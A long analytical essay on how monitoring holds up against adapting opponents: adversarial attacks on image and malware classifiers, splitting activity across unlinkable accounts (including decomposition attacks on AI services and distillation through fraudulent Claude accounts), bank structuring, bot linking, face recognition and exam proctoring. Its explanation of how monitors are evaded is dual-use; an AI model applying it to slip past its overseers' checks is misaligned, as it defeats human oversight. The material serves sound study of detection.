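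Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the test may have helped. They also found that rewording cut one detector's performance by about 15 percent, but that longer texts still improved it.

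Their argument also assumes the monitor knows that all the observations belong to the same person, an assumption that fails if someone splits the activity among several accounts.

### What happens when both sides learn?

Neither the ceiling nor the reply to it predicts how a particular classifier will do against opponents who keep learning. Many defences for image classifiers did well in their designers' own tests but badly afterwards. For example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could break a defence called defensive distillation if they took it into account. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues review this history and conclude that the vast majority of such defences either give limited protection or eventually fail against attacks designed to beat them.

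In their own experiments, both the attacker and the defence can adapt. The attacker sends altered versions of a picture to a classifier and sees only the label that comes back. He succeeds if, within 5,000 queries, he gets the wrong label he wanted while keeping the alteration below a fixed size. The defence monitors the queries and returns a false label for any query that looks like part of an attack. Either side can learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards.

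The researchers tested two existing attacks, BAGS and HSJA, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Every figure is the share of 100 attempts that succeeded.

| | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, attack as published | 5% | 100% |
| No defence, attack learns | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed defence, attack as published | 0% | 7% |
| Fixed defence, attack learns | 93% | 85% |
| Defence learns, attack as published | 0% | 0% |
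| Defence has learned and stops, attack learns | 30% | 2% |
| Attack has learned and stops, defence learns | 0% | 0% |
| Both learn at once, best result for the attack | 5% | 23% |
| Both learn at once, best result for the defence | 0% | 1% |

The fixed defence stopped at least 93 percent of the published attacks. Once the two attacks could learn, it stopped only 7 percent of one and 15 percent of the other. The defence recovered most of this loss when it could learn too. If it learned again after the attack had stopped learning, the attack's success rate fell back to zero. If both learned at once, the attack's success rate never rose above 23 percent.

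In these contests, the attacks' success rates swung back and forth as the sides took turns but, unlike in the spam game, eventually levelled off. The final rate depended on the attack and the pictures. On a collection of handwritten digits, HSJA still succeeded 36 percent of the time when both sides learned and the result favoured the attack. A defence that learns therefore recovers much of what it lost, but it is still not secure.

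The defence lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary users' pictures only slightly, from about 91.7 percent to at least 91.3 percent. But half of the queries in these tests came from an attacker, a far higher share than most services face, and only one attack took place at a time. Each test also had 100 attempts, so even when none succeeded, the true success rate could be up to about 3 percent.

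The defence was less successful against OARS, the adaptive attack that had defeated Blacklight, than the researchers' summary suggests. On the photographs, it stopped every attempt when OARS used BAGS, but half the attempts succeeded when OARS used HSJA. After the defence was retrained against OARS, 5 percent of the HSJA attempts succeeded. A defence trained against one opponent may be only partly effective against another.

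### Malware detectors in 2026

Malware detectors are closer to real monitoring than picture classifiers, because malware writers have been adapting to them for decades. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to disguise malicious Android apps and tested it against seven detectors. The program was trained against a substitute detector, then had up to 20 tries per app against the real target, which returned only a label of malicious or not. The test used only malware that every detector had caught before it was disguised.

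On average, 78.8 percent of these apps got past the detectors. When the substitute closely resembled the target, 96.6 percent did, after an average of fewer than four tries. Changes chosen at random from the same set still got 59.4 percent of the apps through across all the pairings, so much of the loss in detection did not require a skilled opponent.

Random changes also gave a misleading picture of which detectors were good. Where substitute and target matched, random changes defeated a detector called DRMD 16.8 percent of the time and another called RAMDA 82.6 percent, so DRMD looked much safer. The learned attack defeated DRMD 90.2 percent of the time and RAMDA 99.9 percent. The researchers calculated how each change would alter a detector's inputs instead of building every altered app, so the figures assume that all the disguised apps would still work.

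McFadden and colleagues then hardened detectors with 15 rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the operator attacks the detector and adds the successful disguises to its training data. This cut the attack's success rate to below 17 percent, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. Hardening against an older attack instead left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also weakened when attackers could make kinds of changes that the operator had not trained the detector against.

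Routine retraining can undo some of this hardening. Malware and legitimate apps both change over time, so operators regularly retrain detectors on recent examples. Retraining a hardened detector this way restored its accuracy on new apps but made it easier to evade. The researchers avoided this problem by attacking the detector again at each update and including the newly disguised malware in the retraining.

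Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows malware detector designed to keep up with such changes. An attacker with full access to the model still evaded it every time, and one who could only query it succeeded 13 percent of the time. Hardening the detector reduced these rates to as little as 3.2 and 5.1 percent, respectively. The 100 percent rate exaggerates the practical danger, because the attacker with full access altered the numbers the detector received and did not have to produce a working program that would generate them. The 13 percent rate came from altered programs that were meant to keep working.

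Hardening the classifier against one of these attacks gave no useful protection against the other. An operator who tested only the attack used in the hardening would have been too confident in the classifier.

Li and colleagues further reduced the second attacker's success rate, from 5.1 to 3.2 percent, by also hardening the detector on older malware. But its accuracy at detecting malware then fell by 32 to 44 percent, so it would miss many more of the attackers who don't adapt. Training also took about 77 times as much computation.

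## What changes when an activity is spread over many people or accounts?

The spammers and malware writers in these experiments had to change what they sent. Someone with many accounts or helpers can instead divide the same activity among them, so that each account's share is too small to notice. Detection then depends mostly on whether the monitor can link the accounts.

### What division does to a signal

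Suppose a monitor gives each of 10,000 accounts a score for suspicious activity, and the scores of innocent accounts vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If someone's activity adds 10 points to the score of a single account, that account stands far above the rest. If they divide the activity equally among 25 accounts, it adds only 0.4 points to each.

The monitor can try adding scores together. When it adds up a group of *m* accounts, the noise grows only with the square root of *m*, because high and low scores partly cancel out. If *j* of the 25 accounts are in the group, the sum stands above its own noise by

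$$z = \frac{0.4\,j}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If the group consists of exactly those 25 accounts, the signal is 10 and the noise is 5, so the signal is twice the noise. If the monitor can't link any accounts and has to pool all 10,000, the noise is 100 and the signal is only a tenth of it. The last column gives the chance of a flag when the threshold is set so that only 1 percent of innocent accounts or groups exceed it.

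| What the monitor scores | Units above the noise | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| One account with all the activity | 10 | almost 100% |
| One of the 25 accounts | 0.4 | 3% |
| All 25, correctly linked | 2 | 37% |
| Only 10 of the 25, linked | 1.3 | 14% |
| All 25, wrongly linked with 75 innocent accounts | 1 | 9% |
| All 10,000 accounts pooled | 0.1 | 1.3% |

A more accurate classifier would help much less than linking the accounts. Halving the noise in every score would raise the chance of flagging each of the 25 accounts from 3 percent to 6 percent, whereas linking them would give a 37 percent chance of flagging the whole group. But even perfect linking doesn't fully reverse the effect of splitting the activity, because every extra account adds its own noise.

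The monitor can't try every possible group of 25 accounts. There are about 10<sup>75</sup> of them, and a great many innocent groups would score higher than the real one by chance. The 25 highest-scoring innocent accounts, though unrelated, would together score about 15 units above the noise. The monitor therefore has to link accounts by something other than their scores, such as a shared address.

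The calculation also assumes that all accounts have the same amount of innocent activity. Accounts opened for a single purpose may have very little, so linking them adds less noise and makes the group easier to detect. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when a task is divided among accounts an AI service can't link, the service needs further evidence or controls, such as a reliable way to link identities.

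### Cash below the reporting threshold

American banks have dealt with divided activity for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, they must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The threshold is public, so people know smaller deposits don't trigger a report. Dividing cash to avoid a report is a crime called structuring. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the offence covers any amount and any number of people, banks or days, as long as the purpose is to avoid a report.

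A bank can't tell from deposits alone why a customer keeps them to a certain size. A restaurant that often deposits $9,500 may simply take in about that much cash. Banks must also file suspicious activity reports, including on suspected structuring, but FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified in October 2025 that amounts near the cash reporting threshold don't by themselves require one. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash reporting requirement.

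GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Treasury responded in 1987 to structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. The Treasury kept the threshold the same and required banks to add together cash transactions that they know were made by or for the same person on one business day. Three such deposits of $4,000 at different branches count as $12,000, so the bank must report them.

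To aggregate transactions, banks have to know who is at the counter, including people who aren't their customers. Banks disagree about how far this duty goes. One large bank told GAO that it records the person's details from $500 upwards, while three others said they don't do so below $10,000. Banks can also link too many transactions together. One bank encountered reports naming more than 750 parties, and officials from the customs service and a drug task force centre said that large combined reports may mix unrelated transactions and so make the money hard to follow. This is the same problem as the 75 innocent accounts in the table.

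Two other schemes link accounts across banks, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives figures for both. The first lets banks share information about suspected laundering with each other. More than 7,200 institutions have registered for it, but only about 1.4 percent of the year's suspicious activity reports mention it. Linking is much easier when an investigator starts with a name, as in the second scheme, where law enforcement agencies send out the names of people they already suspect. Their requests covered 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per subject.

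Information that links accounts can also serve other purposes. ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) reports that the Treasury has moved to involve banks more deeply in immigration enforcement.

Officials from most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the cash reports and change their behaviour to avoid them. Many saw this as an advantage, because avoiding one report can lead to another. Investigators can look for the attempt to hide, as with the fugitives in Frankfurt who kept their names off their electricity bills. Banks reported suspected structuring more than 900,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, but nobody knows how many of those suspicions were correct or how much structuring the banks missed.

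### What do the banks' reports lead to?

In fiscal year 2025, banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Law enforcement agencies don't open most of the cash reports. GAO found that by the end of 2023, agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to access about 5.4 percent of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Access is a rough measure of use, since one download can include thousands of reports that nobody reads, while investigators can read key details in the search results without opening a report. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems, but even counting most of that access, agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports during 2023.

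Investigators mostly treat cash reports as an archive that they search once they have a suspect. A report is not an accusation, so one that nobody opens is not a false alarm in the usual sense. An estimated 91 percent of agencies called the reports important, but 64 percent said they could have worked about as efficiently from suspicious activity reports.

The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, reports that 88.6 percent of the cases it opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject who appeared in at least one filing under the Bank Secrecy Act. Only 11.7 percent of its investigations began with a filing, usually a suspicious activity report. About one investigation in 93 began with a cash report. The system therefore does much more to add information about people already under suspicion than to find new suspects.

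Teams that review suspicious activity reports seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS. The reports do produce results, but that total doesn't show what share of them pointed to a crime. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN can't tell banks which kinds help.

Inflation has further increased the number of cash reports that banks file. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972, which GAO calculated was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. Because the threshold hasn't kept up with inflation, banks now report a great deal of ordinary business. Adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

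A Senate bill would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). The House Financial Services Committee (2026) criticised FinCEN in June for leaving the threshold unchanged. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is considering higher thresholds that also depend on how long a bank has known a customer. Tying thresholds to the length of the relationship could make sense when activity is split across accounts, because an account newly opened to carry one share has no history.

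*FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a government order requiring certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

The best argument against a higher threshold is that investigators use small reports. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* notes that in nearly half of the investigations IRS-CI opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a cash report under $20,000. The median amounts in the reports it used were between $12,000 and $12,543. But at least nine in ten cash reports are below the inflation-adjusted threshold, so investigators would mostly find small ones even if they picked reports at random.

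### From single accounts to groups of accounts

Social media companies have the same problem with bots, which are accounts run by software that pose as people. Early researchers trained classifiers to judge one account at a time by features such as its followers and posts. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Stefano Cresci, describes how bots then became harder to tell from people and researchers turned to analysing groups of accounts. Cresci and his colleagues developed one such method, which writes each account's actions as a string of letters and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. It can detect bots whose posts and replies look normal when each account is judged alone.

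Looking for links between accounts brings back the problem of rare cases, because there are so many pairs to compare. 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and if 25 of the accounts work together, only 300 pairs join two of them. Suppose those 300 pairs all show some coincidence, such as posting the same web address within minutes. If one unconnected pair in 10,000 shows it too, there will be about 5,000 false links, and only 6 percent of the links found will be real. If one unconnected pair in a million shows it, there will be about 50 false links, and 86 percent will be real.

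Two independent coincidences, each with a chance of one in 1,000, would together be enough. In practice, such coincidences are often not independent. After a goal or an election result, thousands of strangers post the same thing at the same moment, and members of a campaign group may agree to do so without deceiving anyone.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how investigators combine such evidence. The company banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One had generated comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy, which accounts on X then posted. OpenAI connected these X accounts to a second set that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. The second set repeatedly interacted with the first and amplified its posts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same outsider's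 post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it also dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. Many real accounts are new and have few followers, so the case for a link depends on all of this evidence together.

OpenAI was more careful about another overlap, judging that one account's use of images from an earlier operation was insufficient to establish a connection. The company is not neutral, since the false claims were about its product and the other cluster attacked the data centres its business depends on. But it did report that most of the posts attracted little or no attention.

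In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on answers from its AI model Claude. TechInformed noted that none of the three had responded publicly by the time its article appeared. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Network addresses, payment patterns and other metadata helped Anthropic link the accounts. This metadata has little to do with what anyone asked Claude, and innocent people can share it too, for example when they work in the same office.

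It is less clear how quickly the companies detect such groups. The X accounts in OpenAI's case began posting in late 2025 and the company published its findings in June 2026, so exposing them took months at most. But OpenAI doesn't say when it banned the ChatGPT accounts. In Anthropic's case, the accounts had generated 16 million exchanges by the time of the announcement. Companies can fail to link accounts even when there are far fewer of them. OpenAI didn't find the Tumbler Ridge user's second account until the police named the perpetrator.

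Banned groups also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. On its return, the operation seemed to be using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Like a bank, each company can link only the accounts it sees. These reports can't show what share of groups escaped, because they describe only those that companies caught.

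### More participants, more chances of a leak

Dividing an activity among people has a cost that dividing it among accounts does not. Any of them may talk, make a revealing mistake or change sides. If each of *k* people has a probability *p* of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose *p* is 2 percent. The table compares this risk with the chance that a monitor flags the group, using the earlier signal of 10 units and assuming the monitor links everyone correctly.

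| People | Someone gives the group away | The monitor flags the group | At least one of these happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 98% | 99% |
| 25 | 40% | 37% | 62% |
| 100 | 87% | 9% | 88% |

Going from 25 people to 100 makes the group much harder for the monitor to find, but the added risk of a leak more than offsets this. If the monitor can't link the participants at all, a leak may be the observer's only realistic chance of discovering the group. The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, a group of 25 that keeps going for five years has a 92 percent chance of a leak.

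The formula overstates the risk of a leak when whole groups share the same loyalty. Suppose half of all groups are completely loyal and in the other half each member has a 4 percent chance of talking. The average chance per person is still 2 percent, but the chance of a leak among 100 people is now 49 percent instead of 87 percent. The Stasi seems to have met this kind of loyalty in Dabel, where nobody told its officers who had written the graffiti.

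An observer can try to make people more willing to talk. FinCEN offers money to people who report breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, and it evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025. That is far fewer than the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, but someone inside a scheme can explain its purpose, while a bank has to guess it from the deposits.

One person with 25 accounts has no accomplices who could betray him, so software that lets a few people run many accounts removes much of this risk. The operators can still make mistakes. Those running the other cluster in OpenAI's June 2026 report probably worked for a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which set out the operation's aims and its plans for avoiding detection.

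## How well does AI surveillance of people work today?

Dividing an activity among many accounts works because the monitor may not link the accounts to one person. Avoiding such links is harder when a camera recognises the person's face, because police can then connect sightings in different streets on different days, whatever name the person gives.

Recognising someone is a different task from judging what they intend. Face recognition software compares passers-by with pictures of people the police are already looking for, so it can alert an officer to a man who resembles a wanted robber, but it can't pick out a stranger who is about to commit a robbery. To do that, a monitor would have to infer intent from how people move, look or type. The evidence that AI can recognise people is much better than the evidence that it can infer their intent, and a low error rate at one task is no reason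 to expect a low error rate at the other.

### Live face recognition in Britain

To use live face recognition, police set up cameras in a busy place and load a watchlist, a set of pictures of people they want to find. The software turns each passing face into a series of numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers for each picture on the list. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

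| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Metropolitan Police, fixed cameras in Croydon, six months | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 0 | at least 2 |
| Home Office, port of Holyhead, November 2025 | about 7,500 | 0 | at most 1 |

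The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has scanned the most faces. The totals for 2025 come from South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, and the false-alert figures come from the Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, which also reports that a court found the Met's use of the technology lawful. The count of false alerts in Croydon, in south London, comes from the Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The Sussex figures come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, and the Holyhead figures come from the same site's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*.

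According to South West Londoner, only 0.56 percent of the Met's alerts in 2025 were false, down from 87.5 percent in 2020. At that rate, twelve false alerts imply about 2,140 alerts in total, fewer than half of which led to an arrest. A correct alert means the person is on the watchlist, but some people are listed because a court has restricted what they may do, not because the police want to arrest them. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that police are not mainly using the cameras to find serious wanted criminals.

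None of these figures shows how many people on a watchlist walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. The police could estimate this by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged by the Met's facial recognition in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the Met report covered in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that's right depends on how many of the people scanned were black. If a quarter were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 2,400 tries, and if half were, about once in 18. The Met's reply is therefore hard to accept unless about half of those scanned were black, or unless the watchlist itself explains the imbalance. A watchlist with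 many black people on it gives a black passer-by more similar faces to be mistaken for, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, though the burden on people wrongly stopped would be the same.

### Why does a watchlist search raise so few false alerts?

British Transport Police have had far less success than the Met. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and received one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September they had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of about £320,000, with no arrests directly from face recognition.

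Yet the system in the rail trial raised false alerts no more often than the Met's did. The last row of this table covers the earlier hypothetical search for 100 plotters in a country of 80 million, assuming that the monitor misses none of them and raises false alerts at the Met's rate.

| | One false alert per | One correct alert per | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2025 | 290,000 faces | 1,600 faces | 99.4% |
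| Rail trial, to June 2026 | 330,000 faces | none so far | 0% |
| Search for plotters | 290,000 people | 800,000 people | 27% |

The Met's alerts are mostly correct partly because people on its watchlist pass its cameras fairly often, and because it can choose where to put the cameras. If a system looking for plotters had the same false alert rate, most of its alerts would be wrong, because plotters are so rare.

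But a search for unknown plotters could hardly achieve that false alert rate. If a watchlist has *N* pictures and the software mistakes one face for another with a small probability *q*, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert is about

$$P(\text{false alert}) \approx Nq$$

The largest watchlist at Holyhead had 4,868 pictures. If the Met's list had about 5,000, one false alert per 290,000 faces would mean one mistake in about 1.5 billion comparisons. This accuracy is possible because faces differ in many small ways that people can't easily change. By contrast, a plotter's daily life may be much like everyone else's, and the police have no equivalent of a watchlist picture for identifying his intentions.

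Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and made 122 arrests in a five-month trial that ended in October 2026. They reported an error rate of 0.00065 percent, dividing nine false alerts by all the faces scanned. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) divides the same nine by the 292 alerts and gets 3.08 percent. Both calculations are correct, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the second figure. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, notes that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the rate. The police said no false alert led to an arrest.

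The rail police may have found no one because nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, because the software missed those who did, or because wanted people went another way. Computer Weekly reports that British Transport Police promised alternative routes to anyone who preferred not to enter the scanned area. That is a reasonable concession to privacy, but wanted people can use those routes too. The trial's results can't distinguish between these explanations. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that the police nevertheless extended the trial to the Underground in August.

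### Searching recorded images

Police also use face recognition after a crime to identify people in recorded images. In November 2026 the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales criticised how investigators do this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to check it before acting, and some made too few checks. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the algorithm wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, and that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

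Low error rates for live cameras therefore don't carry over to recorded images. An officer in the street can often resolve an alert on the spot, but an investigator working from recordings has only a name and an old picture, and the person named may be miles away and unaware of being a suspect. A larger collection of pictures also raises *N* in the formula and contains more people who look alike.

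In October 2026 French police were searching footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), from the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest. It gives no error rate for the search. An error rate measured on clear portraits would be of limited use here, since people in a riot seldom stand still and face the camera.

### Masks and retrained algorithms

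In 2020, much of the world began wearing masks against COVID-19, which became a large, accidental test of how well face recognition copes when people change their appearance. The wearers were not trying to evade cameras, but the software had to recognise half-hidden faces that its developers had not planned for.

NIST, the US standards agency, digitally added masks to photographs and tested how well 89 commercial algorithms, all from before the pandemic, could match each one with an unmasked photograph of the same person. Even the best algorithms failed to make the match in 5 to 50 percent of cases. False positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, fell slightly, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NIST examines effect of COVID-19 masks on facial recognition software*.

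Later that year NIST tested algorithms that developers had submitted since the pandemic began. NIST reported that error rates in some cases fell to as little as a tenth of what they had been. The average reduction was much smaller, about a quarter according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*, which adds that accuracy was still significantly lower for covered faces. For example, an algorithm that missed 20 percent of masked people would miss 15 percent after an average improvement and 2 percent after the best one.

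Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), who ran the test reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, did not know which algorithms were designed to handle masks, but they saw evidence that a number of developers had adapted. The average across algorithms may therefore combine results from companies that had retrained their software for masks with results from companies that had not yet tried.

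This was an easier task than watching a street. The algorithms compared one photograph with one other rather than with a whole watchlist. Most people in the photographs were looking straight at the camera, as ASIS International points out, and people walking through a station often aren't. The masks also stayed the same while the developers worked. In the experiments with spam filters and image classifiers, a defence often recovered when the defender adapted last, as the developers did here. NIST's test did not measure how well the new algorithms would work if people trying to avoid recognition adapted to them.

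### Does face recognition reduce protest?

A low rate of false alerts doesn't reveal what cameras do to political life. The best evidence on that comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, linked three sets of records:

- 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, which a global database had extracted from news articles. They include protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott.
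- Nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which 28,023 were between public security bodies and companies that make face recognition software.
- Daily readings of 18 kinds of weather from 260 stations.

Local police bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. So a simple comparison of unrest across places could make the software look useless or even harmful.

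The economists therefore looked at how prefectures responded to weather. Some conditions make protest more likely, for example by making it easier to gather. If face recognition works, the same favourable weather should lead to less additional unrest where the police have more of it. Leaving out the controls for local wealth, population and revenue, their model is

$$U_{it} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 W_{it}A_{i,t-1} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

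*U* is unrest in prefecture *i* in quarter *t*, *A* is the face recognition its police had bought by the previous quarter, and *W* is how favourable the weather was to protest. As in the study of Upper Silesia, α accounts for whatever is fixed about a place and γ for whatever affects all places at once. The effect of the weather on unrest is β₂ + β₃*A*, so a negative β₃ means face recognition weakens that effect.

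| | Effect of favourable weather on unrest, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Average amount of face recognition | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation more | 0.69 |
| Average amount of face recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 |
| One standard deviation more of the combination | 0.34 |

Face recognition cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and combining it with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce it, which suggests that being able to identify people mattered more than filming them. Police departments that had bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of those they hired went to desk jobs.

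The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. It is at the edge of conventional statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, and the evidence is somewhat stronger with all the controls. Weather alone also did not predict local unrest well, so Beraja and colleagues combined it with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, which is not random in the way weather is.

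Better-run local governments might both buy more technology and have calmer streets. To check this, the economists repeated the calculation with face recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect. But that estimate and the one for police purchases are both so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance, so the check is less decisive than it appears.

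The study found smaller surges of unrest, but not less unrest overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more face recognition went with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, while more face recognition combined with cameras went with 0.25 standard deviations more unrest. Police buy cameras where they have had trouble, so this doesn't mean that cameras cause protest, but the effect on the total amount of protest remains unknown.

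The data also can't show how the software worked. Police may have identified people at a protest and warned them afterwards, or people may have stayed home because they expected to be identified. Fear of being identified would fit the finding that countries with a secret police force tend to have less protest. People with that fear could still express the same discontent in ways that a news database doesn't record.

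Chinese internet users have evaded censors for years by changing their wording. When censors removed posts in the name of a "harmonious society", users joked that their posts had been "harmonised". When that word became risky too, many wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same in Mandarin. Users have kept finding new substitutes as censors have caught up with earlier ones.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible because words are much easier to replace than faces. People can rewrite a post in seconds, but anyone who joins a crowd shows a face that cameras may recognise years later. Changing words also has a limit, because readers have to understand the new term, and once enough of them do, a censor can learn it too. The practice has lasted a long time, so censors haven't stopped it, but its survival doesn't show what share of posts gets through or how much people decided not to write.

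### Can software recognise cheating?

During the pandemic, many universities moved exams online and used proctoring software, which monitors students through their webcams and computers and flags suspicious behaviour. The software is meant to infer intent, because looking away from the screen is harmless unless the student is looking at something forbidden.

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) reports a rare controlled test of Proctorio, a widely used proctoring product. Thirty computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands sat a mock exam under it. The researchers asked six of them to cheat without being caught, and five others to be honest but act nervous. Staff who did not know the students' roles reviewed the recordings.

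| | Cheaters caught, of 6 | Honest students suspected, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 0 |
| Human reviewers | 1 | 1 |

The software gave each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and with its standard settings nobody reached 60, the score that counts as high. A lower threshold would not have helped much, because only one of the six cheaters was among the fifth of students with the highest scores, about as many as a random choice would have included. The researchers, who by then knew who had cheated, also looked for settings that would expose each cheater. For three of the six, they found none that would lift the student into the top fifth, because the software's measurements did not set those students apart.

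The human reviewers were not an independent check, because they relied on the software to decide what to watch. They watched a recording in full only if its score was above 30, and below 20 they looked at a few samples. They also found whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking through the moments the software had marked. If a monitor marks the wrong moments, reviewers who work this way will mostly look at those.

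With only six cheaters, the result is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to about 39 percent. The students were also unusually capable opponents who knew one another and could compare ideas. But an earlier, more informal test at Twente had suggested that the software could hardly detect ordinary, non-technical cheating either. Proctorio pointed to three other studies with larger samples, but Motherboard found that none was a controlled experiment. They relied on surveys or statistical models of how much cheating there was.

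Most of the Twente students nevertheless believed that the software would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compared it to a placebo. There is some evidence for such an effect. In a study they cite by Dendir and Maxwell, average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20 percent after the teachers introduced proctoring with a different product from the one used at Twente, probably because many students stopped cheating. Another study they cite found a much smaller difference and attributed it to anxiety. Any deterrent effect is fragile because it depends on students believing that the software can catch them, and they can read the published results from Twente.

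Later evidence is about grades. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* used data from a Dutch economics programme to compare online exams with supervised exams in a room. Grades depended on students' abilities and backgrounds in much the same way in both, and a search for suspicious patterns gave no sign that cheating had increased. This is reassuring about the exams, but the study didn't test whether proctoring detects cheating. The Twente experiment is now several years old and covered one product, so a new trial with more students and current software would be needed to find out whether detection has improved.

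### Monitoring without published error rates

Police are expanding both kinds of monitoring. In January 2026 the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced the country's largest roll-out of face recognition, and London's Metropolitan Police planned permanent live cameras on Oxford Street, one of the city's busiest shopping streets, from December. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that the force is also adding drones.

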